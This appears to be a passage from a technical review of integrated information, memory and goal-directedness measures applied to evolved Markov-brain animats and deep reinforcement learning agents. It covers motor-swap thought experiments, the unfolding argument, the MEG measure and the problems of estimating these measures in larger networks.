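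Actual causation can identify which units produced a movement, but not whether the movement helped the agent do its task. An animat that dodges every block it should catch may still have long internal chains of causes. Combining the method with knock-outs would help, because an experimenter could disable a unit only at the moments when it is a cause and check whether the agent then fails more often.

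### Rewarding agents for the measure

Evolution can get stuck when several changes help only in combination. A unit that stores a block's direction brings no benefit until another gate uses it, so selection on task performance alone may lose the unit before such a gate appears. Rewarding stored information could preserve the unit until then.

In *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems*, Jory Schossau, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze multiplied task fitness by one of eight measures, including R and several measures of network structure, in 128 runs of 10,000 generations. One task required agents to integrate information and the other required memory and logic.

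If an agent's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness, two hypothetical agents with the same task score would each have a 50% chance of being the next parent. If a reward for the measure then multiplied one agent's fitness by 1.5 and left the other's unchanged, their chances would become 60% and 40%.

Schossau and colleagues conclude that well-chosen measures can help evolution find the best solutions. They graph the gains but do not state by what factor evolution sped up. Their results and conclusions are also inconsistent about sparseness and the gamma index, two measures of how densely a network is wired, so it is unclear from the preprint which measures failed.

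The evidence is strongest for R, because Kirkpatrick followed it up with many more runs. In block catching, Markov brains from 800 runs that rewarded R scored higher on average than those from 800 ordinary runs (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷). With so many runs, even a modest difference would give a tiny p-value. Kirkpatrick also tested the agents with block sizes and sensor gaps they had not evolved with. Wherever the two groups differed significantly, those from runs that rewarded R did better.

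Rewarding R also made evolution less dependent on the number of test trials. Kirkpatrick calculated both fitness and R from random subsets of the 64 possible trials, and the agents evolved on far fewer trials still performed about as well as those evolved on the full set. One likely reason is that a trial yields only one right or wrong decision, whereas R uses the agent's internal states at every step.

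Rewarding R may also help because the experimenter's list of features gives selection extra information about the task. It favours agents that store those features, even before they can use them. A useful control would reward agents for storing an irrelevant feature, such as the block's colour. If that helped as much, the benefit would come from storing information in general, or from adding variation to the fitness scores. Φ needs no list of features, so a benefit from rewarding it would be harder to attribute to information from the experimenter.

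Kirkpatrick looked for the reason in the evolved controllers and their ancestors. Controllers evolved with and without the reward had similar structures, and loops of one or two units made up about 8% of connections in both groups. The groups differed in how mutations along the line of descent changed R and fitness. Kirkpatrick concludes that the reward works by changing the course of evolution rather than by producing a different kind of circuit. If so, the experiments show that R is useful for guiding the search, but they don't show that the finished agents rely on stored information more than other agents with the same score.

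When Kirkpatrick sorted agents by R and smearedness, those with intermediate smearedness had the best average scores. The best range was 3.6 to 4.5 in block catching and 2.7 to 3.6 in the number task. An experiment that rewarded only the highest or lowest smearedness could miss these ranges.

Penalising a measure would be a more informative test of whether a task requires it. Selection could reward maze performance and penalise Φ. If fit animats then evolved with Φ below the minimum that Joshi and colleagues observed, that minimum would not be a real limit. If none evolved in many long runs, the case for a limit would be stronger, though the search might still have missed a solution.

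## Whether the measures grade goal-directedness or only adaptive complexity

Selecting for or against a measure can show whether a task requires it, but not whether agents with higher values are more goal-directed. The argument that they are relies on lineage studies, in which Φ, R and other measures tend to rise as animats evolve and get better at their task. According to this argument, an animat that performs better pursues its goal more effectively, so the measures grade goal-directedness.

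This argument treats the fitness function, which the experimenter wrote, as the animat's own goal. Even if that is acceptable, a measure and fitness can rise together during evolution but change independently when someone alters the agent. A designer can change an animat's behaviour without changing the measure, or the reverse. Instead of goal-directedness, the measures might reflect adaptive complexity, meaning internal structure that selection favoured because it helps with a task, whether or not the agent has goals.

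### Swapping the motors

An animat's fitness depends on how its controller is connected to the world, which the Φ of its hidden units does not measure. If an experimenter swaps the left and right motor outputs of a fit block-catching animat whose motors do not feed back into the controller, the animat will move away from blocks it should follow. The swap leaves the hidden units' transition probabilities unchanged, so their Φ in IIT 3.0 stays the same in every state. The average Φ over a trial might change, because the animat's mistakes alter what it senses and therefore which states it enters. Swapping the two sensors as well would restore the original score, because the game is symmetrical and the animat would then be a mirror image of the original.

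A simplified game shows this. A block lies to the left or right of the animat and is either small or large, with all four combinations equally likely. The animat senses the block briefly, and then its sensors turn off. Hidden unit U stores the side (1 for left) and V stores the size (1 for large). The animat then makes one move, which should be towards a small block or away from a large one. It moves left if U XOR V is 1 and right if it is 0. These moves are correct in all four cases, but swapping the animat's motors would make them all wrong.

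While the sensors are off, U and V preserve the two bits by copying each other at every step. The bits keep changing places, but U XOR V stays the same. Two units that copy each other have a Φ of 1 in IIT 3.0, and swapping the motors doesn't affect this. R is 2 bits before and after the swap, because the hidden units still determine the block's side and size. Neither measure depends on the outcome of the move.

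A driver whose steering has been reversed soon notices and corrects for the change, which is good evidence that the driver still wants to get home. An animat with fixed gates keeps repeating its mistake, so there is no such evidence for the reply that it still has its goal and has only lost the means to achieve it.

The learning animats of Sheneman and colleagues are more like the driver. Swapping two of their actions would give them another of the 24 assignments they evolved to handle, so they would probably recover, at least if the swap came before they had settled on an assignment. But their stochastic interaction, a measure of integration, fell as they learned, so it would be a poor guide to which agents can correct for a swap.

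### The same behaviour without integration

A designer can also change Φ without changing behaviour. In the simplified game, the hidden units can be rewired so that each copies itself instead of the other. This leaves U XOR V unchanged at every step, so the animat makes the same decisions after any delay, with the same number of units, but Φ falls from 1 to 0. Evolution also produced perfectly fit animats with a Φ of zero, but they may not have behaved exactly like the integrated ones.

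Most recurrent controllers have no such simple substitute, but a designer can "unfold" any of them into a feed-forward network that works for a limited time. Here is one way to do this for an animat with four hidden units and a trial of 36 steps.

1. The designer makes 36 copies of the hidden units and arranges them in a row. Gates that used to connect the hidden units to one another now lead from each copy to the next, and the sensors feed every copy.
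2. Each copy gets an extra marker unit. A single "on" signal passes from marker to marker, one copy per step.
3. Each copy can drive the motors only while its marker is on.

At every step, the marked copy is in the state the original hidden units would be in, so the animat moves the same way. No signal returns to an earlier copy, so Φ is zero. This controller needs 180 hidden units instead of four, and it stops working after step 36.

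Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use such replacements to argue against IIT as a theory of consciousness. Their argument has four premises:

- The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which are ultimately based on people's reports of their experience.
- For any recurrent system, there is a feed-forward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
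- No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
- Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they want to explain.

They conclude that IIT is false if unfolded networks can be conscious, and untestable if they cannot.

Doerig and colleagues also show how to raise Φ as high as one likes without changing a network's function. They insert a highly integrated network into a feed-forward one, then add a feed-forward stage that reverses the inserted network's effect. If an animat's controller has a Φ of zero, adding two idle units that copy each other is enough to give it a main complex with a Φ of 1.

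Unfolding makes a network much larger, so one could still argue that Φ reflects how compactly a network performs its function. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, therefore looked for feed-forward networks of the same size as the original. Their simplest example is an AND gate and an OR gate, each of which takes input from itself and the other. Hanson and Walker report that this pair has a Φ above zero. In the feed-forward version, the first unit copies its own state and the second is an OR gate that takes input from both units.

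| AND/OR state | Next state | Matching COPY/OR state | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |

In both networks, three states stay as they are and the fourth leads to one of them. Only the labels of the states differ, but Φ is zero in the second network because its first unit receives no input from its second unit.

This works only for some networks. The states must divide evenly into ever smaller groups whose members always move together, and Hanson and Walker acknowledge that some computations on three bits require feedback. They also claim, based on a theorem about breaking automata into simpler ones, that every system with a Φ above zero has a feed-forward equivalent if size doesn't matter. With binary units, the equivalence holds only for a limited time. Without outside input, a unit that depends only on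 itself settles into a cycle of one or two steps, and each later unit can at most double the cycle's length, so a feed-forward network of binary units cannot repeat a three-step cycle indefinitely.

Hanson and Walker infer that Φ has no direct evolutionary benefit, because survival depends on which computation an organism performs, not on how it represents the states. Selection can still favour Φ indirectly, as it probably did in the block-catching animats, which had few hidden units. There, a high Φ can indicate adaptive complexity, but not reliably, because surplus circuitry can also raise it.

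### How proponents of integrated information theory reply

Proponents of IIT, including Oizumi and colleagues, accept that feed-forward networks can reproduce the behaviour of integrated ones. In their view, Φ measures how a system is implemented, so they see no problem with systems that behave the same having different values. One later defence of IIT, summarised in the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), is that the unfolding argument assumes behaviourism and functionalism. On this view, two systems may be the same in every respect that behavioural experiments can test, "except for consciousness".

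The unfolding argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, because if researchers can use internal structure as evidence of consciousness, they can distinguish an unfolded network from the original. *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) replies that consciousness as IIT defines it has no effect on anything measurable. It would then have no effect on people's reports of their experience, yet IIT relies on such reports for its axioms.

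Both sides of this dispute agree that the same behaviour can occur with or without integration, so the question about goals doesn't depend on which side is right. If goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, Φ can't grade it. Φ might measure it if it is a property of an agent's internal organisation, but this would need an argument connecting integration to goals.

### What it takes for an animat to have its own goals

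*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two animats with perfect scores on the easiest block-catching task. The hidden units feed back to each other in only one of them. An observer can accurately describe either animat as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, but this is just the rule the experimenter used for selection. Albantakis asks whether it corresponds to anything in the animat itself.

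She argues that R cannot answer this question, because it may reflect correlations that are meaningful to the observer but have no effect in the animat. She therefore looks for "intrinsic" information, which exists only if one part of the system constrains the past and future states of other parts. Any goal that is meaningful to the animat must be contained in these constraints.

The constraints must also belong to a single entity, which in IIT means a main complex. The two hidden units of the integrated animat form a main complex, which gives them a boundary with the rest of the controller. Albantakis describes the other animat as a cascade of switches, where any boundary would be arbitrary. She concludes that one has to understand "what the system *is*, rather than what it *does*" to find out whether goals are meaningful for it.

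Albantakis does not claim that the integrated animat has goals. Its two hidden units form at most three mechanisms, which could at best make very simple distinctions, such as "same" or "different". She thinks intrinsic goals require an enormous number of mechanisms, and leaves open what kind of structure would be enough. In her account, integration is necessary but not sufficient for having goals of one's own, and a rise in Φ from 0.5 to 1 does not make an animat twice as goal-directed and may not make it more goal-directed at all.

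This account handles the motor swap well. If the goals lie in the hidden units, swapping the motors leaves them intact, as with the driver. But the account doesn't show how to tell which goal a structure contains. The constraints between U and V are the same whether the animat catches small blocks or large ones, so we can't use them to tell which it wants. It also isn't obvious why something must be a unified entity in IIT's sense to have a goal, unless one already accepts the theory's account of experience.

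### Information that helps an agent survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert start from outcomes instead. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), they define semantic information as information about the environment that a system needs to continue existing. They use a viability function to measure how well the system maintains itself. They then scramble the correlations between system and environment and calculate how much this changes viability after a chosen time.

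Swapping rocks between fields has little effect on whether they survive the year. But if a bird that has hidden food is moved to a randomly chosen forest, its memory of the hiding places becomes useless and the bird is more likely to die. The bird's information therefore has a high viability value, unlike the rock's.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure semantic information by scrambling as much of an agent's information about its environment as they can without changing its viability, then counting the bits that remain. In their model, an agent starts in the middle of five locations and has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about where the food is. It can eat food at its own location or next to it, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle locations, and only about 1.37 bits are semantic.

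A second version of the agent runs away from the food. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, because those bits still affect its survival. But their viability value falls from about +22.1 bits to −13.7 bits, because the agent would now do better without them. This change is much like swapping the motors, and it shows that the number of semantic bits alone does not measure how successfully an agent pursues a goal.

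The same calculation works for the simplified block game if viability is the probability of a correct move. Scrambling all the stored information makes the animat guess, which lowers this probability from 1 to 0.5, so the information has a value of +0.5. For the animat with swapped motors, scrambling raises the probability from 0 to 0.5, so the value is −0.5. In both cases only one of the two stored bits is semantic, because the animat needs only the information about which move is correct, not the side and size separately. If it also stored the block's colour, R could rise to 3 bits while semantic information stayed at 1.

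The choice of viability function is the weak point for animats. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy, because living things must keep themselves in a small set of ordered states. An animat that always settles into the same state has zero entropy, and so the highest possible viability, even if it never catches a block. Using the game's score as the viability function avoids this, but then the goal again comes from the experimenter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the function, but reply that almost any goal requires at least continued existence. That is reasonable for organisms but doesn't help with a simulated animat that cannot die during a trial.

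### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares an agent's decisions with those we would expect if it were pursuing a particular outcome.

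1. The experimenter chooses the agent's decisions and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome.
2. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, a program finds the most random policy that achieves it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Together, these policies represent agents that pursue the outcome with different degrees of competence.
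3. The program selects the policy that best predicts the agent's actual decisions. MEG is how much better it predicts them than random guessing does:

MEG = max E[log π(D | situation) − log(1/n)]

Here D is the decision, π is one of the policies from the second step, n is the number of possible actions, and E is the average over the agent's behaviour. For several decisions, the terms are added together.

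In the simplified block game, where a correct move has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, MEG reduces to 1 − H(q) bits, where q is the probability of a correct move and H(q) is the entropy of a coin with that probability. MEG is 0 for an animat that guesses, 0.28 bits for one that is right 80% of the time, and 1 bit for one that is always right. At or above chance level, MEG rises with fitness by definition, so a correlation between the two would not be a discovery about evolution.

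MEG is also 1 bit for an animat that is always wrong, such as the one with swapped motors. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because consistently bad performance is no more likely to be accidental than consistently good performance. They mention that one could give such an agent a negative score instead.

| | U and V copy each other | Same animat, motors swapped | U and V each copy themselves |
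|---|---|---|---|
| Correct moves | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Φ (IIT 3.0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R for side and size | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Semantic information | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Value of that information | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| MEG for correct moves | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| MEG with a sign | +1 bit | −1 bit | +1 bit |

Only the signed measures group the animats by success. In the full game, each wrong move changes what the animat senses next, so swapping the motors would probably not produce a perfect failure, and the unsigned MEG would therefore fall as well.

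MEG depends heavily on which outcome the experimenter considers. If the utility function can depend only on whether the animat catches the block, and not on the block's size, MEG is 0. The animat catches half of the blocks, so neither a desire to catch them nor a desire to avoid them predicts its moves better than guessing. By contrast, an animat that always moves left scores 1 bit if the outcome is its own movement. MacDermott and colleagues therefore regard MEG as evidence about goal-directedness relative to the chosen variables, and stress that a low value does not show that an agent lacks goals.

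MEG does not measure competence either. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a small grid without falling off a cliff. Enlarging the goal lowered MEG for the task's reward, even though the agent used the best policy each time. Many policies can reach an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it.

### Behaviour, internal causes or both

If goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, the two animats with perfect scores in the simplified game are equally goal-directed, which seems right because they make the same move in every situation. This approach also works for agents whose internal structure nobody understands, but the result depends on the situations in which the experimenter observes the agent. The unfolded controller would match the original for all 36 steps and then stop, so a test limited to one trial would not reveal the difference. MacDermott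 and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if an early decision leads them into different situations.

On an internal account, a goal is one of the causes of behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes goals as representations that control rational behaviour and that an agent can combine with each other and with new knowledge about the world. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can form the goal of running it without getting injured. The ability to combine goals in this way requires much more than a high Φ, and it is a reason to distinguish goals from reflexes and habits that happen to produce good results.

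The block-catching animat does not clearly meet this standard. When V is on, it could mean "the block is large", which is a belief, or "stay away", which is closer to a goal. Both interpretations fit everything the animat does, because V has only one use. The animat should be able to use a belief about size for a different goal, such as catching only large blocks, and to pursue a goal using other information, but it would need new gates to do either with V.

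In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise behavioural measures for depending on how researchers formalise goals and agents, and internal measures for depending on how they interpret internal states. Both kinds of measure also assume that researchers can list the possible goals and specify them precisely enough to test. The block game illustrates the first two problems, since MEG changes from 1 bit to 0 depending on which outcome researchers choose, and V has two plausible meanings. These problems are more serious in some cases than in others. Researchers can test several outcomes with MEG and look for new situations in which two interpretations of V predict different behaviour.

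Combining the approaches would make each less dependent on such choices. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could separate real goals from those that predict behaviour only in familiar situations, and they hope to apply MEG to utility functions defined over a network's hidden states. Researchers testing for goal pursuit in language models also have to choose between examining behaviour and internal states. An experimenter could move the block after an animat has sensed it, swap the motors, or flip a hidden unit, and check whether the animat still works towards the same outcome. R could help identify which unit to flip, and an analysis of actual causation could show whether that unit produced the movement, but the evidence for a goal would come from how the animat responds.

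## Computing the measures beyond a dozen binary units

Most of the controllers described so far have about a dozen units, while networks trained by gradient descent can have thousands or millions. The same measures are hard to apply to these larger networks because there are too many ways to divide the network, too many states it could be in, and too few recorded steps to estimate the probabilities. A method that solves one of these problems often leaves the others unsolved.

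### Too many partitions

The number of candidates for the minimum information partition grows faster than exponentially with the number of units. The number of two-way splits alone roughly doubles with each added unit.

| Units | All partitions | Two-way splits | Two-way splits into equal halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4,140 | 127 | 35 |
| 12 | 4,213,597 | 2,047 | 462 |
| 18 | 6.8 × 10¹¹ | 131,071 | 24,310 |
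| 100 | 4.8 × 10¹¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 5.0 × 10²⁸ |

The second column counts the undivided network as one partition. Edlund and colleagues handled networks of up to 18 units with a fast exact algorithm that doesn't store all the partitions. Finding the main complex takes even longer because every subset of the network has its own partitions, about 27.6 million in total for 12 units.

Most of this computation comes from the normalization in the 2011 measure. Effective information (EI) can only rise or stay the same when a group splits further, so without normalization a two-way split always attains the minimum, and 2,047 tests are enough for 12 units. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) makes the same point about measures of synergy. It also separates two questions that the normalized search combines. The first is whether any cut leaves the system nearly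 intact, and here lopsided cuts that remove a single unit should count. The second is where the system naturally divides into modules, and faster methods for finding those already exist.

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, avoid normalization by considering only splits into equal halves. The number of such splits grows almost as fast as the number of all two-way splits, not with the square of the number of units, as they write. For 100 units, the restriction shortens the search by a factor of only about 13.

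Larger networks therefore need shortcuts. Toker and Sommer's method, described by Mediano and colleagues, uses the network's modules to suggest a few candidate partitions and tests only those. It can handle hundreds of units, but it overestimates integration if the candidates don't include the weakest partition. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) instead measures integration between pairs of electrodes and treats the results as link strengths in a graph. A standard algorithm can then find the weakest cut quickly, but pairwise links miss joint effects such as XOR.

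A proof can sometimes replace the search over partitions. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) solves a normalized partition problem for networks of any size whose connections form cycles, a regularity that evolved controllers rarely have. The paper enumerates partitions only to check the answer for two to eight units.

### Too many states

For 12 binary units, a joint table of two successive states has 4,096 × 4,096 cells, or about 16.8 million. Each additional unit multiplies this number by four. For 100 units, the table has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ cells.

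The table can be smaller if the units update independently given the present state, which is always true of deterministic gates. It then needs only one probability per unit for each present state, or 49,152 numbers for 12 units. But the number of rows still doubles with each added unit. At a million states per second, setting the system to each state once would take about 13 days for 40 units and 36 years for 50.

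Going beyond a dozen binary units is mainly a problem for interventional measures such as Φ in IIT 3.0. With observational measures, an animat in a maze may enter very few states, and the difficulty is getting a long enough recording.

### Too few samples

Mutual information estimated by counting states is too high on average. Even if two variables are unrelated, their combinations almost never occur in exactly the expected proportions, and any deviation makes the estimate positive.

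The approximate size of the error follows from the entropies. An entropy estimated from N independent samples is too low by about (number of possible outcomes − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and the joint entropy H(X,Y) is the most underestimated of the three because it has the most outcomes. If X has K states and Y has L, the errors combine to give

bias ≈ (K − 1)(L − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

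For the maze animat's sensorimotor information, K is 64 and L is 4, so with 10,000 samples the bias is about 0.014 bits, which is negligible. For predictive information, K and L are both 4,096, and the same formula gives a bias of 1,210 bits, although predictive information cannot exceed 12 bits here. The formula is the first term of a series, and it is usable when there are several times more samples than joint states that can occur, but meaningless when there are far fewer.

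With very few samples, the estimate depends mostly on the length of the recording. Suppose a 12-unit network jumps to a completely random state at each step, so its predictive information is zero. In a recording of 100 transitions, nearly every state occurs only once, so each state seems to determine the next one perfectly, and the estimate is about log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Shuffling the order of the "next" states and repeating the calculation can expose this problem. Here the shuffled data would also give about 6.6 bits, so the original estimate is no evidence of predictive information.

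Edlund and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps per animat, far fewer than the 16.8 million cells, but most of those cells never occur. If an animat moved among only 100 states, and all transitions between them were possible, the bias in its predictive information would be about 0.07 bits. With 50 states, it would be about 0.02 bits. EI is biased upward too, because it subtracts the conditional entropy of the whole network, which is the most underestimated term. Fit animats probably enter more states than unfit ones, so this bias could slightly strengthen the correlation between Φ and fitness.

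### Continuous activations

The units of most trained networks take continuous values, which researchers usually sort into bins before counting. The number of bins affects the result. Suppose one unit copies another whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mutual information is 1 bit with two equal bins, 2 bits with four, and 10 bits with 1,024. The true value is infinite, because an exact copy of a continuous number carries unlimited information. Noise makes the true value finite, but it then depends on how much noise the experimenter assumes.

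Finer bins also bring back the problem of too many states. Twelve units with four bins each have 16.8 million states, and a joint table of two successive states has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ cells. Hintze and Adami's split at the median keeps the table small, but it records only whether each unit is above or below its median.

Binning can also create the appearance of memory. Suppose a unit's value halves at every step, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and the experimenter counts it as on above 0.3, so its states are on, on and off. The exact value always determines the next one, but an observer who sees only that the unit is on must also know how long it has been on to predict its next state.

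This is a serious problem for IIT. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that Φ has no unique value if a system's next state depends on more than its present one. IIT also starts from a uniform distribution over all states, which doesn't exist for continuous values without fixed limits. A unit whose output always lies between −1 and 1 avoids this second problem, but Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether IIT's quantities stay finite as the bins shrink.

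Neural estimators of mutual information avoid bins. A typical one trains a second network to distinguish genuine pairs of values from mismatched ones, and the better the network does this, the higher the estimate. In one common version, the network picks the genuine partner out of N candidates, and the estimate can't exceed log₂ N. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits, even if the true value is 50. Estimates from versions without this limit tend to fluctuate widely when the true value is high.

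These estimators are even less suitable for Φ. They are designed to give lower bounds, but Φ depends on differences between information values, and the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. An exhaustive search over two-way splits of 12 units would also need an estimate for each of the network's 4,095 non-empty subsets, which could mean training thousands of estimators for a single animat.

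### What the substitutes preserve

Researchers often describe simpler measures as approximations of Φ. Barrett and colleagues object that an approximation requires a known limit on the error, and that the substitutes applied to brain data are only proxies, as a country's economic output is for its standard of living. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) classified 420 possible measures by how they divide a system and compare probability distributions, and found that only a handful have a minimum set of desirable properties.

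Stochastic interaction avoids the partition search by treating each unit as its own part, but it can be far higher than Φ. It still requires the conditional entropy of the whole network, so the numbers of states and samples remain a problem. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses the same fixed partition to measure synergy, and shows how to split the total into contributions from successively larger groups of units.

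Gaussian measures assume that all values follow a joint normal distribution, so entropies depend only on variances and covariances. Twelve units then need 300 numbers instead of the 16.8 million cells, and 100 units need 20,100. These measures still require the partition search, however, and like G-autonomy they detect only linear relationships. They therefore miss XOR gates, which makes them a poor choice for Markov brains.

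Integrated information decomposition, or ΦID, is meant to show what kind of integration a network has. It extends partial information decomposition to both the past and the future of a system with two parts. Information in each falls into four categories (shared, unique to one part, unique to the other, and synergistic), and pairing past with future categories gives 16 terms. One, for example, is information that only the first part had and only the second part has later. When two units copy each other, their 2 bits of Φ in the 2011 version consist entirely of transfers of this kind, with no synergy.

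With two parts, there are only nine mutual informations from which to calculate the 16 terms, so researchers have to add a definition of shared information, and their choice can change the result. For Gaussian systems, Mediano and colleagues define synergy as the whole network's information about its future minus that of its most informative part. Under this definition, two unconnected units that each preserve their own value have positive synergy, whereas other definitions give zero. The number of terms also grows from 16 for two parts to 324 for three and 27,556 for four.

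Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, offer a faster alternative called M-information. It measures how much the information between a system's past and future exceeds the minimum possible for a system with the same relationship between each past unit and each future unit. Computing it requires no partition search, and for Gaussian variables the calculation is an optimization problem with a single solution. With 10,000 samples, the error in the pairwise part of the information was below 1% for every system size they tested. Their applications to brain recordings were smaller, covering pairs of electrodes in a macaque and groups of two to 11 channels in mice.

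State differentiation measures how many different states a system can enter, or how much those states differ. Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, defined two versions:

- D₁ is the number of states that can follow when an experimenter sets the system to every possible state.
- D₂ is Σ uᵢ(1 − uᵢ), where uᵢ is the probability that unit i is on at the next step if its inputs are random.

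Four two-unit networks show how much these substitutes differ. All starting states are equally likely in each network. Stochastic interaction equals the 2011 version of Φ when there are only two units.

| Network | Stochastic interaction | M-information | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Each unit copies itself | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Both units take the XOR of the pair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
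| Each unit flips a new coin | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

M-information is zero in the first row because each unit's future depends on only one other unit. It therefore measures something narrower than Φ, and a network that is highly integrated in the 2011 sense could have no M-information. D₂ does not distinguish the four networks, and D₁ is lowest for one of the two integrated networks.

Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that differentiation can indicate Φ only in a system already known to be integrated. They tested differentiation as an indicator in 56 animats that had evolved for high Φ rather than for a task, half with four hidden units and half with three. After adjusting for this difference, they found that average Φ, as defined in IIT 3.0, correlated with D₁ at 0.668 and with D₂ at 0.452. D₁ therefore accounted for about 45% of the variation in average Φ, and D₂ for about 20%.

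They also proved that low differentiation limits the average Φ, but the limit is very loose. For four units with maximum differentiation, the limit is 120, while the median in their animats with four hidden units was 1.434.

Differentiation is easier to estimate than Φ because an experimenter can vary an agent's inputs instead of imposing its internal states. Marshall and colleagues gave random inputs to the 46 animats with working sensory connections. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 7.8% for D₁ and 12.5% for D₂, and their correlations with Φ fell to 0.519 and 0.334. Animats evolved for a task would be a harder test, because many of the perfect block-catchers of 2014 had a Φ of zero and differentiation could not have identified them.

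### Six measures on the same small networks

Mediano and colleagues compared six measures on simulated networks with continuous Gaussian values. In the simplest network, each of two units receives input from itself, the other unit and a noise source. The researchers then made the noise in the two units more and more alike, without changing the connections.

| Measure | What it quantifies | Effect of more similar noise |
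|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum information | Information in the whole minus that in the parts | Falls below zero |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty added by separating the parts | Rises without limit |
| Integrated synergy | Information that only the parts together provide | Falls to zero |
| Decoder-based Φ | Information lost by a decoder that ignores links between parts | Falls to zero |
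| Geometric Φ | Distance from the closest model without those links | Stays the same |
| Causal density | Average transfer entropy between units | Falls to zero |

All six measures are supposed to measure much the same thing, yet some rise, some fall and some stay constant. How they differ also depends on the network. In an eight-unit network that an earlier study had optimized for high Φ, integrated synergy rose slightly as the noise became more similar.

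The measures agreed better when Mediano and colleagues ranked six networks of eight units. A one-way ring ranked first on most measures, and the fully connected network ranked last on all six measures. But integrated synergy and geometric Φ ranked the networks in the same order as predictive information, which doesn't measure integration. The rankings also depended on the overall strength of the connections. When it was lower, two networks optimized for Φ scored higher on Φ than the ring.

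Mediano and colleagues favour integrated synergy, decoder-based Φ and causal density because these generally rose as connections grew stronger and fell as the noise in different units became more similar. They describe stochastic interaction as mostly reflecting the noise that units share, which adds to the concern that part of the maze animats' Φ came from shared sensory input. They compared the measures only on linear networks with continuous values, so their results cannot show how large that part is. For networks of 12 binary units, researchers could find out by calculating several of the measures on the original recordings and checking whether each still rises with fitness.

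## Measurements on deep reinforcement learning agents

Deep reinforcement learning trains an agent's network, which has several layers and often thousands of units, to collect more reward. Like animats, these agents are convenient to study because their actions change what they sense next, the simulator can log the full state of the world, and the hidden units of a recurrent network can serve as memory.

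Deep reinforcement learning agents also differ from evolved animats in that their units take continuous values, so every information measure depends on an estimator. A designer fixes the wiring and training changes only the weights, so a recurrent network has feedback loops from the start, whether or not the task needs them. There is no line of descent, so researchers instead compare checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Successive checkpoints resemble each other as successive ancestors do, so the independent data points are again the separate runs.

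### Hidden states and the correct belief

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) reports the closest counterpart of R, the information that internal states carry about the world beyond the current sensor readings. The agents observe only part of their world. An ideal observer would combine all of an agent's past observations and actions into a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. Lambrechts and colleagues calculated this belief and estimated its mutual information with the network's hidden state throughout training.

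One task is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the end of a corridor 50 or 100 steps long, where a signal shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far junction. After that it observes only "corridor" or "junction". The agent gains 4 points for finding the treasure and loses 0.1 for bumping into a wall. In the other task, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses mountainous terrain and receives only a noisy measurement of its altitude. In a harder variant it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

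The networks learned to predict the future reward of each action. Lambrechts and colleagues tried five kinds of recurrent unit, including LSTMs and the simpler gated recurrent units (GRUs), with four training runs each. They estimated mutual information with a neural network trained on 10,000 samples.

| Task | Linear correlation of information with return | Rank correlation | Rank correlation within each kind of unit |
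|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, some moves random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.66 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.59 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.23 to 0.69 |

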